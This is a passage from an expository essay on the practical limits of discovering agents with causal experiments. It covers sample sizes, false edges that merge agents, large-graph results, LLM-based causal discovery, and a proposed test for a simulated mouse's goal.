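In a system with ten ordinary variables and ten two-valued mechanisms, suppose an experimenter assumes that only mechanisms influence mechanisms. To find the arrows into one mechanism, she puts the other nine into each of their 512 possible combinations of settings and observes how the tenth responds. Doing this for all ten mechanisms takes 5,120 periods of learning. If each period needs 1,000 trials to settle and another 1,000 to measure, she needs about 10 million trials. These would take almost 20 years with a mouse that ran one trial a minute, day and night, or 17 minutes with a simulator that ran 10,000 trials a second.

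Memory is another obstacle, because when a subject remembers earlier experiments, the result of each one depends on those before it. The mouse that follows its lifetime record needed 1,000 trials to overcome the habit it had formed in the previous 1,000. To avoid this, the experimenter needs a fresh mouse for every setting or, with software, a saved copy to restart from. But people can't forget an earlier experiment on request, and an economy can't start again from the same state.

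### How much data a comparison needs

In a finite sample, the mouse's choices will almost never be divided in exactly the same way under two settings, even if its rule hasn't changed. The experimenter therefore needs a threshold for how large a difference has to be before she counts it. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. If the mouse goes right with probability $p_1$ under one setting and $p_2$ under the other, the number of independent trials she needs under each is about

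$$7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

| Chance of going right under the two settings | Trials needed under each |
|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 |
| 70% and 65% | about 1,400 |
| 70% and 69% | about 33,000 |

Halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. This matters because even a shift of one percentage point counts as an arrow.

An experiment on a learning system needs several training runs under each setting, because two copies of the same program, trained in the same environment from different random starting points, may learn different policies. A million trials with one trained copy would measure that copy's policy very precisely but wouldn't show whether an intervention or chance had produced it. If 90% of runs learn to go right before a change and 50% do so afterwards, the experimenter needs about 17 runs under each setting to detect the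 difference, however many trials each run contains.

Repeating the comparison under many settings causes the most trouble. The procedure draws an arrow if it finds a difference under any setting of the other variables. In the mouse example, there are 16 settings for each pair if every variable has two values. With a 5% chance of a false alarm under each, the chance of at least one false alarm for an absent arrow is

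$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%.$$

About 13 of the 23 absent arrows would then appear in the graph. Fifteen of the 23 would break the rules for a mechanised graph if they appeared, for example by running from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. If the tests were independent, the procedure would almost certainly stop with an error before labelling anything.

The critic who worried about noise also mentioned the vast number of conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still associated among cases where other variables have the same values. Shah and Peters, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), proved a limit on such tests when the variables are continuous. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate below some level for every possible distribution without the association, it can't detect any real association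 more often than that level. The limit arises because two cases almost never have exactly the same value of a continuous variable, so a test has to compare cases with similar values. This works only if the researcher can assume that small differences between those values don't matter.

This result is a problem for the faster designs, which infer arrows from conditional independences. It matters less for leave-one-out discovery, because the experimenter sets the other variables to exactly the same values in both halves of a comparison. With continuous variables, though, she can try only a few of the infinitely many settings, so she could still miss an arrow that shows up only at settings she didn't try.

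### From false edges to false agents

A false arrow between two mechanisms matters most if the procedure also marks it as terminal, because the procedure may then report an agent that doesn't exist or merge two agents into one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system contains no agents and that each ordinary variable has its own mechanism. Suppose also that every ordered pair of ordinary variables independently has a 1% chance of producing a false terminal edge.

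| Ordinary variables | Expected false edges | Variables with a false label | Share in one large "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 17% | No large group |
| 20 | 4 | 32% | No large group |
| 50 | 25 | 63% | About to form |
| 70 | 48 | 75% | About half |
| 100 | 99 | 86% | About four fifths |

The last column uses the standard theory of random graphs, which is approximate for graphs this small. While each variable has on average less than one false edge, these edges form only small clusters. Once the average passes one, at about 51 variables, one cluster begins to merge with the others, and with about 70 variables it contains half of them. A third of the labels are already false with only 20 variables.

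With 50 variables, about 15% of them would have false edges running both in and out, and so would be labelled both decisions and utilities. This can't happen under the assumptions of the correctness proof, so it is a useful warning sign. The pseudocode doesn't check for such contradictions, but an experimenter easily could.

A stricter threshold removes false edges but also some real ones. The next table again assumes 50 variables, one test for each ordered pair, and just enough data to detect a real edge 80% of the time at the 5% threshold. The last column is for an agent with five nodes joined by four edges, so if the experimenter misses any of these edges, the nodes are no longer all connected.

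| False-alarm threshold | Expected false edges | Chance of detecting a real edge | Chance that the agent stays whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 123 | 80% | 41% |
| 1% | 25 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 31% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.25 | 14% | 0.04% |

No threshold gives a good result with this amount of data, so it is better to collect more. Detecting real edges 80% of the time at the 0.01% threshold takes less than three times as many trials as doing so at the 5% threshold.

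Testing in two stages would take even fewer trials. She could test every pair at the 1% threshold, then retest those that passed, using fresh data and ten times as many trials per pair. Only about 25 of the 2,450 pairs would pass the first stage by chance, so the second stage would add roughly 10% to the total number of trials. It would reduce the expected number of false edges to 0.25 and keep nearly all of the 59% of real edges that passed the first stage.

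In the full procedure, noise can also erase a real agent, because a single false alarm in the comparisons that cut a decision off from its effects removes the terminal mark. If the experimenter makes 100 such comparisons, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, a real terminal edge has a 37% chance of keeping its mark. Trying more kinds of cut makes the test more thorough when the results are exact but less reliable when they are noisy. The experimenter could reduce this problem by removing a mark only if the response was large or recurred in fresh training runs.

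### Large graphs on average

Worst-case results can make causal discovery in large systems look harder than it is. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies the average case, motivated by applications such as gene networks, where a dataset may contain hundreds or thousands of variables. In its model, the researcher intervenes on single variables chosen at random, then puts all the variables in the causal order that best fits the observed effects. The error rate is the share of true arrows that point the wrong way in this order.

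In dense random graphs, the expected error rate falls in proportion to $1/d$ as the number of variables $d$ grows. In sparse random graphs, where each variable has only a few arrows, the error rate may not fall to zero, but its typical deviation from the average shrinks roughly as $\log d / \sqrt{d}$. Simulations agreed with these predictions, so larger graphs don't necessarily have higher error rates.

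The model leaves out most of the difficulties described above. It has no feedback loops, and it excludes sampling error by assuming that an intervention on one variable detectably changes another if and only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The error rate also doesn't count false arrows, which are the errors that merge agents. Even at a constant error rate, a larger graph has more wrong arrows, and identifying an agent with a single terminal edge depends on getting that one arrow right. The results are therefore more encouraging for roughly mapping a gene network than for determining whether a particular variable is a decision.

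### Language models as a shortcut

A language model could suggest a causal graph in seconds, with no experiments. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports poor results on Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which models read a list of correlations among up to six variables and judge whether a causal claim follows. GPT-4, now a very old model, scored 29.1 out of 100 without training on the task. A smaller model trained on the task scored 92.0, but earlier work had found that such models fail when the variables are renamed.

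Roy and Parbhoo offer a proof that the usual kinds of training can't fix this. Descriptions of two different graphs may share almost all their words, and a model that scores them by their similarity gives them almost the same score. The theorem covers only models whose internal features barely change during training, so other models might still succeed. Their leading example is also unconvincing, because it compares the chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ with the fork $V_1 \leftarrow V_2 \to V_3$, which imply the same independences. No method, with or without a language model, could distinguish the two using correlations alone.

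They instead ask the model smaller questions. A separate program keeps a list of candidate graphs and picks the yes-or-no question that best divides them, such as whether $V_3$ would change if somebody set $V_1$. It then uses the answer to update the probability of each graph by Bayes' rule. If the answers are right 80% of the time, each answer quadruples the odds of the graphs that agree with it relative to those that don't.

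Roy and Parbhoo call these questions interventional, but the model answers them from a text, without any intervention. If the text doesn't contain the information, repeating the question can't supply it. Roy and Parbhoo report that their method beats two trained models by an average of 24% on a new benchmark with 7 to 24 variables. However, the correct answer to all 18,000 questions in that benchmark is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score, and a high score is only weak evidence that a method can find arrows.

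Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, argue that language models shouldn't add arrows to a causal graph. An arrow may reflect the data, a common belief in the model's training text or the wording of the prompt, or the model may have invented it, and nobody can tell afterwards which. They would let a model check data, explain methods and suggest assumptions, but have explicit algorithms calculate the graph and the user make every important choice.

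They illustrate this with nearly 20,000 people's answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire. An algorithm grouped many of the items around hidden variables that resemble familiar traits such as extraversion. They think a careful assistant would present such a group as a hypothesis for experts to examine, not as a discovered trait. The example shows how they want people to use the tools, but it doesn't test whether following their rule makes graphs more accurate.

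Their argument is especially strong when the aim is to find agents. A language model given variables named "price" and "profit" will probably label the price a decision, but it probably won't do the same for the rock width if the variables are "rock width" and "tank level". Most people would make the same judgements from the names, and Kenton and colleagues designed their test to replace such judgements with evidence. Researchers could still save time by using a model to suggest which pair to test first. A bad suggestion would waste an experiment, but it wouldn't put a false arrow in the graph.

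### Does anyone have to run the test?

In the discussion below Kenton and colleagues' summary of the 2022 paper, Tom Everitt wrote that the paper's main purpose was to clarify how concepts such as influence, incentives and agency are related. He thought it "almost irrelevant" to the paper's value whether practical algorithms for causal inference exist.

Roman Leventov objected that the paper repeatedly mentions causal experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put his point slightly too strongly. He said it matters that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this gives the concepts a definite meaning even if nobody can run the experiments. But he didn't claim to have an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment, which he considered impossible for now, and he didn't expect anyone to automate causal inference soon.

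The paper partly supports both of them. Kenton and colleagues write that the experiments can be applied to real systems or used in thought experiments, and that their algorithms open a path to inferring game graphs automatically, especially where experiments are easy to run. In their later, more cautious abstract, they still promise to discover agents "from empirical data". Leventov was therefore right that they claim to offer more than conceptual clarity.

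Everitt's position is strongest for systems whose workings people already understand. Nobody had to train an actor and a critic to resolve Christiano's puzzle, because anyone who knows the design can work out that the actor would follow the critic's estimates if they changed. Researchers who don't know what a trained network is pursuing can't use a thought experiment to work out how it would respond if its actions had different effects. They have to change the effects and observe what it does. These are the systems where an unnoticed agent would be most worrying. If the test can be run only in principle, researchers know what they need to find out about them but have no way to do so.

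### Testing one suspected decision

The test is most practical in small simulated systems, as Kenton and colleagues suggest. In these systems, an experimenter can set every mechanism in the code, start each experiment from the same saved copy and run many copies at once. She also usually knows where each round begins and ends, so she doesn't have to guess which variables are mechanisms.

Even there, she would do better to test a specific suspicion than to search for every possible arrow. Suppose she suspects that a simulated mouse chooses its direction for the sake of the cheese. She needs only three pairs of settings:

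1. On the normal ice, she trains copies with the cheese mostly on the right and others with it mostly on the left.
2. She repeats this on a floor that always carries the mouse to the right.
3. She repeats it on a floor that always carries the mouse to the left.

If the cheese is the mouse's goal, the policies should differ within the first pair but not within the other two. The whole test takes 240,000 trials (six settings, 20 training runs per setting and 2,000 trials per run), or 24 seconds on the simulator described earlier. She can then add floors that make the mouse's choice irrelevant in other ways, since a policy that still responded to the cheese on one of them would fail the test.

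Causal discovery is harder for large AI systems because each training run takes so much compute. Retraining a language model for every setting of ten mechanisms, as in the earlier example with 5,120 periods of learning, would be infeasible. The text version of the mouse's game needs far less compute because a written record of earlier trials replaces training. But it can't show whether training would have produced a different model if the model's actions had had different effects.
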